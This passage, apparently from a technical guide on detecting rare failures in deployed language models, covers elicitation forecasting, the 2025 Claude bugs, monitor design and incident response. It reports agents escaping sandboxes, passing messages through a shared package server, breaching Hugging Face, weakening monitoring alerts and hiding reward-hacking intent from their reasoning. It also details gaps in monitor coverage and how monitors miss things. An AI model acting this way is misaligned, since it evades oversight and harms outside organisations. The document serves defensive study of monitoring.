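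Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. In an invented example, the top 1% of queries each have at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, as it did from 6 to 4, the top 0.01% will have at least about a 1 in 460 chance and the top 0.001% at least about 1 in 60. A team that tested 1,000 queries could therefore expect the worst query in a launch of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

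The quantity −ln(−ln *p*) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, where *p* is the highest elicitation probability expected among them. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

One test of this method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From between 100 and 1,000 queries, it forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

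Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although the same instructions can be worded in many ways. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the new queries came from the same source as the test queries. Real users may find new uses for a model or adapt their questions to get past its refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating the forecast with live traffic, which would partly address this.

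In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models and measured the chance that a model would give an answer an AI judge rated harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

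Importance sampling avoids the need to generate 10,000 answers. Researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an event. This method could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

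The most harmful of 25 rewordings of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised one model's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little reassurance about others. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of their reworded questions were good predictors of the worst results in the other 70%, but all the questions came from the same source. Their experiments also did not include reasoning models or conversations of more than one turn.

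Importance sampling works less well when the team doesn't know in advance what behaviour to look for. In one test, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a bad event after collecting the samples. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on answers that met the old definition. Liu and colleagues' own method was off by 1% to 14%. It samples from the unaltered model but stops some replies partway and continues several copies of the more suspicious ones. However, it is only modestly more efficient than direct counting. In another test, on an event with a chance of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples, and the variation between runs was larger than the estimate itself.

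An estimate of zero may mean only that the method failed to find an input that triggers the event (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). In tests on very small models, the best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. A method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily. Such a method may suit a team checking for catastrophic behaviour, but would waste reviewers' time if the fault were minor.

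### Measuring the wrong thing

A larger sample does not help if the fault barely affects what the test measures. Suppose a fault causes mistakes in 10% of programming tasks, and the model repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. The score on a test that checks only the final code will fall by 1 percentage point, even though users saw mistakes in all the affected tasks and waited while the model fixed most of them.

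A multiple-choice test might show no fall at all. Increasing it from 1,000 questions to 100,000 would cut the standard error from about 1.3 points to 0.13, but the expected change would still be zero, so the team would only become more certain of the wrong conclusion. Similarly, OpenAI's release tests had no specific check for excessive flattery and did not stop an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that increased it.

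### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

All four causes help in understanding three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in late summer 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Customers reach it through Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company wants users to get the same quality everywhere, so it has to check each change on many combinations of hardware and software.

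The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary, shorter requests to servers being prepared for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could handle up to a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers.

| Date in 2025 | Where | Share affected by the routing error |
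|---|---|---|
| From 5 August | Sonnet 4 | About 0.8% of requests |
| From 12 August | Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% of requests at the peak |
| 27 August to 16 September | Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% of requests |
| 31 August, worst hour | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests |
| During this period | Active Claude Code users | About 30% had at least one misrouted message |

Anthropic has not said how much worse the misrouted replies were. If they scored 30 points lower, the average score would have fallen by 0.24 points in early August and by 4.8 points in the worst hour.

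The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests because most people send many messages. If the service misrouted 0.8% of messages at random, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. At 16%, someone who sent two would have about the same chance. In fact the errors were clustered because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

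The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The third bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, discards the least likely and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that used different numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most likely. On 26 August they released a proper fix and removed the workaround.

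The workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the TPU software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which gave completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault came and went depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed that this bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

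Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked performance figures and made spot checks. It also tested changes on canary groups, which are small groups that receive a new version first. The company says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It does not explain why the canary groups showed nothing. Their small size may be one reason, since the routing error at its original rate would have affected only about 80 of 10,000 requests. A canary test of a new model also would not reveal the effects of a later load-balancing change.

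Users noticed the bugs first and reported problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

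Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when and how its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers, but they often kept engineers from reading the replies they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported two bugs on its status page and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. By 12 September it had identified the causes and put remedies in place. It closed the incident on 17 September, but the corrected routing did not reach all of Amazon Bedrock until 18 September.

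Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from faulty ones, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. Such tests could have targeted the token-selection code directly, but they too might have missed a bug that disappears when debugging tools are running.

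Complaints about a general decline can have several small causes rather than a few large ones. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool Codex and found no single large problem. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and gradual shifts in the tool's behaviour.

### Splitting the figures

A team can avoid dilution by measuring the affected group separately. To detect a fall from 80% to 50%, it needs only about 36 questions per version if every question goes to the faulty servers, but 280,000 if it tests the whole service and the fault affects 1% of requests. Splitting results by user group and task also shows when the mix of users or tasks has changed.

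It is hard to choose how to split the figures before anyone knows where the fault is. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists software versions, the choice of GPU, compiler settings and routing errors among the factors that can alter a model's output. With three types of hardware, three routes, five user groups and ten kinds of task, a team has 450 combinations to check. Testing each with 36 questions takes 16,200 questions per version, which is manageable. Detecting a rise in a rare event from 0.1% to 0.2% in every combination would take more than 10 million requests per version. Very small groups also create a privacy problem, because a chart may effectively describe a single customer.

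More charts also mean more false alarms. If a team tests 100 independent charts at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect five alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. If the team repeats the tests every hour with fresh data, it can expect 120 false alarms a day.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of charts. With 100 charts, each raises an alarm only at the 0.05% level, and the chance of any false alarm across all of them falls to just under 5%. But real changes become harder to detect. Comparing 0.1% with 0.2% takes about 56,000 requests per version instead of 23,500.

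Another option is to keep the 5% level and check each alarm again with new data. On average, the second check will confirm only 0.25 of the five false alarms. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a real fault, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Charts are rarely independent, and one overloaded group of servers can trigger dozens of alarms at once.

Kübler and colleagues compared ways of combining results from several tasks. Pooling all the questions worked best when a fault affected every task, while looking for the largest drop on any single task worked best when the fault affected only one. Since a team usually doesn't know which kind of fault to expect, it may want to do both and allow for the extra false alarms.

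### Comparing whole distributions

Two versions of a model can have the same average rating but give very different replies. Suppose reviewers rate each reply 1, 3 or 5. The old version's ratings are 10% ones, 80% threes and 10% fives, and the new version's are 30% ones, 40% threes and 30% fives. Both average 3, but the share of very poor replies has tripled.

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) recommend running the same task many times and comparing how often each kind of answer appears. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In the example, it is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

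This method is expensive because it repeats every task many times, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that it may still miss rare events. It is also subject to dilution. If a fault affects 1% of replies, the total variation distance cannot exceed 0.01, however bad those replies are. In the example, chance alone would typically produce a distance of about 0.02 with 1,000 ratings of each version. Teams therefore still need to split the data first.

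### Continuous checks on live systems

Tests before release cannot catch a fault that begins later, such as the load-balancing error. To catch such a fault, a team can send test questions through the live service at regular intervals. A 1,000-question test every hour adds 24,000 requests a day, or 0.24% of the traffic on a service that handles 10 million requests a day. The team has to direct questions to every type of server, because random routing would send too few to a small faulty group.

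Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to test with fewer questions. They ran one model ten times on a large set of questions and found that, on nearly half of them, it was either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions almost halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed when the researchers compressed the model.

Tracking token probabilities is cheaper still, though it shows only that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes hourly checks over more than four months on 189 public endpoints (the addresses through which customers use a model), which found at least 37 likely changes. At the prices used in the paper, checking one endpoint every hour for a year cost $0.14, compared with $332 for a method that used benchmark questions. A team could run the cheap check on every endpoint and save the benchmark questions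 for those where it detects a change.

Both kinds of check use prompts that the developer chose in advance, so nobody has to read customers' conversations, but the checks can miss problems that arise only in real use. Anthropic asked users to keep reporting poor replies, because their descriptions and examples had helped its engineers isolate the three bugs.

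## Monitoring what the system writes and does

A team has to examine the transcript to find out whether a model gave a false answer or did something nobody asked for. A large service produces too many transcripts for its staff to read, so developers search most of them with automated methods and have people review the sessions that look worst. The table compares the main methods. Its costs and delays are rough estimates because they depend on session length and on how a team sets up each method.

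| Method | What it examines | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading a sample | Whole transcripts | Minutes of staff time per transcript | Hours to days |
| Text classifier | The words of prompts and replies | Much less computation than the model itself | Usually under a second |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it works | Very little extra computation | Almost none |
| Model-based monitor | Prompts, visible reasoning, replies and tool calls | A large model has to process the whole session again | Seconds to minutes after the end of a turn |
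| Investigating agent | The session's full history, plus files and logs | High per case, but only for flagged cases | Minutes |
| Human investigator | All of the above, plus what colleagues know about the task | The highest per case | Minutes if an alert pages someone, otherwise hours or days |

### From random samples to model-based monitors

The simplest method is to pick transcripts at random and have people read them. This works well for common problems, including ones nobody thought to look for, but poorly for rare ones. If 10 of a million sessions are bad, a team that reads 200 has about a 0.2% chance of seeing any of them. It would have to read about 260,000 for a 95% chance.

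Teams can also read sessions that are more likely to contain faults, such as the longest ones, those with the most tool calls, or those that users complained about. These sessions can't show how common a fault is overall, so the team still needs the random sample. Privacy rules may restrict both kinds of reading, as they did when Anthropic's engineers tried to diagnose the Claude faults of 2025.

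A text classifier can learn from labelled examples to tell ordinary programming questions from requests for malware. It is fast enough to check every reply before the user sees it. However, it works best on text similar to its training examples, and a fault often isn't visible in the reply, such as when an agent writes that all the tests have passed but never ran them.

A probe applies the same idea to the model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, it calculates thousands of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

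*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using examples where they already know whether the model was, for instance, deceiving a user. With 10,000 activations, the probe needs 10,000 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions.

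A probe can still work when the model writes down little of its reasoning, but a high score isn't enough to tell what happened. The probe may also miss misbehaviour that wasn't in its examples. OpenAI is still assessing whether its own probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

A model-based monitor reads the transcript along with instructions about what to look for, then writes a judgement. It can compare different parts of a session and detect, for example, that an agent claimed to have run tests but made no tool call that would have run them. For a 100,000-token session, the monitor has to process 100,000 tokens of prompt, although the judgement may be short.

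Monitors can also look for faults that nobody has defined in advance. OpenAI has used reasoning models to read real conversations for subtle signs in users' reactions that the monitored model had failed to help them, even when the users weren't aware of a problem.

After a monitor flags a session, an investigator has to work out what happened, and the transcript may not be enough. The engineers who studied the ROME agent, for example, needed both firewall records and training logs to connect suspicious network traffic to the model.

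### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose again that 10 of a million sessions are bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours.

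The team can pass these alerts to another monitor that examines each session more closely. If this monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. People can read those 18 transcripts in three hours.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
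| Still flagged after the closer check | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

The calculation assumes that the two monitors make errors independently, which may not be true, especially if both use the same model or read the same text. For example, a harmless security test that resembles an attack could trigger both. If the closer check wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 300 would remain. Giving the closer check different evidence, such as network logs, makes shared errors less likely.

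### OpenAI's disclosures of March and October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the monitor was based on OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The monitor processed full sessions, including reasoning and tool calls, and OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, it produced the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier and none at the highest severity.

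If there were 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000. Even if every one of those alerts was false, the false positive rate at that level was about 0.005%, far below the 0.1% in the example. Nobody can calculate the monitor's recall from these figures, because the number of bad sessions it missed is unknown. The absence of highest-severity alerts is therefore reassuring only if the monitor would have flagged such a case and graded it correctly.

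The monitor also reviewed sessions after the agent had acted, so an alert could limit damage but not always prevent it. AINews reports that OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and move towards checking actions before they run.

OpenAI monitored nearly all coding traffic, but it had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors in the cybersecurity evaluations where the July 2026 incident began. In that incident, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It then extended monitoring to other training runs and evaluations that used tools. It put the extra computation at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, so a task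 that occupied 100 processors would need about 20 more.

OpenAI described the expanded system more fully on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI describe four layers, which use more computation as a case becomes more suspicious.

1. **Probes** check the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs skip this layer and go straight to the reviewer.
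2. **A reviewer model** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. **An investigating agent** reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth further study.
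4. **A cross-check against outside evidence**, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs, telemetry and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

The reviewer would normally never see a problem that the probes miss, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. In the example of a million sessions, this would add about 50,000 sessions, but there would be only a 5% chance that they included the one bad session the probes missed. A false positive rate of 1% would also produce 500 false alerts from these sessions. The sample is better at revealing large gaps. If the probes had missed 1,000 bad sessions, it would include about 50 of them.

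The reviewer checks sessions from frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Top-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only when paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent to page people at all hours for every kind of work. Alerts from frontier training can page someone at night, while most others page people only during working hours. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, so an alert there might come just as quickly but go unread for much longer.

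By late October, the system covered all internal Codex traffic, as well as every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It also covered most work with models that OpenAI considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

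OpenAI has adapted the system for some public use of its most capable models, but the public version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. Agreements not to retain customers' data may limit how much of a session the monitor can read.

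OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra or Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the post contains no detection rates, so outsiders can't repeat the base-rate calculation with OpenAI's numbers.

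Developers can also graph the number of flags over a training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company uses these graphs to spot new kinds of misbehaviour and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It warns that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. A change to the monitor can also alter the count. Running the old and new monitors on the same stored transcripts would show how much of a rise or fall came from the change of monitor.

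### The July replay and the September detection

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with its expanded monitoring system running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the agents.

These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The replay also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI strengthened the system after the incident and knew what had gone wrong. A replay also can't show whether the person who received the alert would have understood it and acted in time. In a stricter test, OpenAI would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on incidents its designers had not seen. It would also run the same settings on many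 ordinary sessions to count the false alerts.

A case in September 2026 is stronger evidence because the monitor had to work during a live training run. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

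One success is still weak evidence of how often the monitor works. A monitor that caught only 5% of such escapes would have had a 5% chance of catching this one, so this case can't rule out a 5% detection rate at the usual 95% confidence level. A company is also more likely to know about the escapes its monitors catch than about those they miss.

### How much the monitors covered

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not apply to the expanded version. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to remove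 sensitive information from the summary released to the public.

METR's researchers estimated that OpenAI's internal monitoring system was set up to check only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure that OpenAI reported in March, which covered coding traffic in an earlier period. But Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored may also have gone unreviewed between May and July.

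The review also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI first told the researchers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but later said that one fix was still in progress. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Coverage limits how many bad sessions a system can catch. The two monitors in the base-rate example together catch 81% of the bad sessions they examine. If they examine only 85% of all sessions, they catch 0.85 × 0.81, or 69%, of all bad sessions, assuming bad sessions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. If bad sessions are concentrated in unmonitored work, as in July, the share caught can be close to zero.

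### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, can reveal why it did something. A reviewer may see a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. But a model can leave a plan out of its reasoning, and training can make this more likely. If developers lower the reward whenever the reasoning reveals misconduct, the model can avoid this penalty by behaving better or by no longer mentioning the misconduct. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in how they were rewarded but hid their intent to do so in their reasoning.

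The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers its misbehaviour monitors, and keeps the sample in training. This avoids teaching the model to hide from the monitors, but if the reward was high, training may reinforce the misbehaviour. The developer has to correct the misbehaviour in another way, for example by fixing the task or its scoring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the model's monitorability had fallen compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. It evaded monitoring in some tests where OpenAI told it to do so.

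OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to a task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had used to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

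The researchers gave one version of the monitor only the reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything. They scored each with a measure called g-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor identified multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the negative cases.

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
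|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the fall in the reasoning-only score came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so, but length didn't explain all of it. In one set of health questions, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that information. Some of the improvement in the actions-only score is also less encouraging than it looks. In one test, both models copied confidential figures they had no permission to share, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

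Monitors that could see the reasoning or the full session performed substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI expects action-only monitors to catch many highly destructive acts. They are much less useful for detecting a model that deliberately does poor work, because that work can look the same as an honest failure.

OpenAI argues that alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, is the main protection, and that monitoring is an additional layer. It reports that Astra respected security restrictions better than Sol and, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 45%, flags would halve without any change in behaviour, and a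 smaller fall could explain part of the difference. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the claim that it is better aligned doesn't rest on the flags alone.

Others are more worried, including some of OpenAI's staff. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now". In Axios's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, said the loss of insight was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI understated how much monitorability it had lost.

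The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently confirmed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. It measured how difficult a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, based on how long a person would need to solve it. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, which means Astra can do more work without leaving written reasoning for a monitor to read.

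OpenAI says it didn't intend the change and is investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. If so, leaving rewards unchanged when a monitor flags something may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. The company found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be greatest in tasks that need little reasoning.

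Teams should therefore treat empty reasoning as missing evidence. They should also graph how often reasoning is empty and how long it is, using the same tasks for each version. Shorter reasoning can look like an improvement on a speed dashboard, as with Claude Code's lower effort setting.

### Checking that the monitor works

A dashboard may show no alerts because the model behaved well, or because the monitor crashed, stopped receiving transcripts or sent its warnings to an address nobody reads. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had weakened alerts in an internal monitoring system. A team therefore needs to keep checking that the monitor itself works.

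A basic health check is a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals. A separate system alerts someone if the messages stop. A heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so the team should also compare the number of sessions the monitor has reviewed with the number the servers have processed. If the servers have processed 1,000,000 sessions and the monitor has reviewed 900,000, the team needs to explain the missing 10%. The age of the oldest unreviewed session shows whether the monitor is falling behind.

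To test the rest of the alert path, the team puts an artificial transcript containing a known violation into the normal stream and measures how long the warning takes to reach the on-call responder. If it does this every hour, it should discover a broken path within about an hour. It should use several kinds of violation and replace them regularly, because a monitor can keep passing the same easy test while missing other violations. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for new ways to make a model misbehave, which also lets it check whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the behaviour.

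False alerts can also help the team detect a fault. The two monitors in the base-rate example should produce about 18 alerts per million sessions. If alerts arrive independently, the chance of no alerts in a million sessions is *e*<sup>−18</sup>, or about one in 66 million, so a day without alerts would almost certainly mean a fault. If a monitor normally alerts only once a month, a day without alerts is normal, and the team has to rely on test alerts.

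The agents being monitored should not have permission to change the monitor, its thresholds or its alert rules. Any such change should require a person's approval and trigger a notification through a separate channel.

Teams also have to decide what happens when a safeguard stops working. A safeguard that fails open lets the models continue without it, while one that fails closed stops them. OpenAI designed Control Room, a service it announced in November 2026, to fail closed. The service authorises research jobs to run OpenAI's models and can stop them. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if Control Room becomes unavailable, the servers refuse every request from those jobs. An outage therefore interrupts research, so the staff notice it immediately.

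## Responding to alerts during a test run

When an alert arrives during a test run, the on-call responder may have to decide whether to stop the run before anyone knows what caused the alert. In a public launch, a team can often deal with a serious fault by returning users to the previous version, but that option doesn't exist in a test run. Stopping the run wastes computing time and delays research, while letting it continue may give an agent time to do more damage.

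### Seven steps

The response has seven steps. Each needs certain information and someone with the authority to act on it.

| Step | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event | The original log entry or transcript, and a second record of the same event | To read logs and transcripts |
| Find the workload | A register that links machines, accounts and credentials to runs, models and owners | To search every team's runs |
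| Judge severity | Which limits the activity crossed, how many runs show it, and whether it affects outsiders | To set a severity level without the run owner's agreement |
| Contain | How to stop the run, and what it shares with other systems | To pause other teams' work |
| Preserve records | Where the logs, transcripts and disks are, and when the system deletes them | To copy data and suspend deletion |
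| Escalate | Who is responsible for security, safety, the model and outside contacts | To wake senior staff and notify affected organisations |
| Decide when to resume | The cause, and evidence that the remedy works | To approve or refuse a restart, whatever the run's deadline |

Confirming an alert establishes only that the event happened, so the responder still has to assess its severity. For example, a responder may confirm that an agent probed the network but close the alert as a false alarm because probing is normal in a cybersecurity test. This mislabels a true alert and skips the severity assessment.

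Finding the workload can take a long time if runs share accounts. At OpenAI, many research runs used the same credentials for one internal server, so an entry in that server's log could have come from any of them.

Severity depends on which limits an agent crossed as well as on the damage so far. If an agent sends one harmless message through a channel it shouldn't have access to, it has done no damage, but the message shows that the isolation between runs has failed.

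Comparing the cost of a pause with the expected loss from continuing can help a team decide whether to pause. Let *p* be the probability that an alert marks the start of a serious incident, *L* the loss if that incident continues, and *C* the cost of pausing. If a pause would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. For example, if a pause costs $50,000 and the incident would cost $10 million, the team should pause at any probability above 0.5%. These figures are invented, and harm to outsiders is hard to estimate in dollars, but waiting until an incident seems likely usually means pausing too late.

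Pausing a run preserves its state for investigators, whereas ending it may destroy evidence. If the agent has created accounts or copied credentials, other agents may find and use them even after the run stops, so the team also has to disable the accounts and revoke the credentials.

Escalation includes notifying affected parties outside the company. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government website without being instructed to. The company notified the government about three months later through a public email address. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had treated the incident as a technical matter. He conceded that it should have contacted officials directly.

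Before restarting the run, the team should ask why the model misbehaved as well as how, because the same model given the same tasks may look for another way around the controls.

### OpenAI's signals and decisions from May to July 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, describes the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these events involved ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a package server, which supplied software for agents to install. Agents discovered they could also use the server to leave messages for one another.

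| Signal | What it showed | What it left open | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: unauthorised messages and internet access | Two kinds of isolation had failed | How many agents and runs were involved | An internal team | No intervention that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June: alert about a port sweep | Agents in an evaluation were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network | How much control they had gained | On-call staff | Let the evaluation continue |
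| 4–5 July: package server unavailable | Agents had administrator control of the server | Whether they would try again on a new server | Incident responders, but their leaders were unaware of the message board's existence or significance | Rebuild the server and resume on 7 July |
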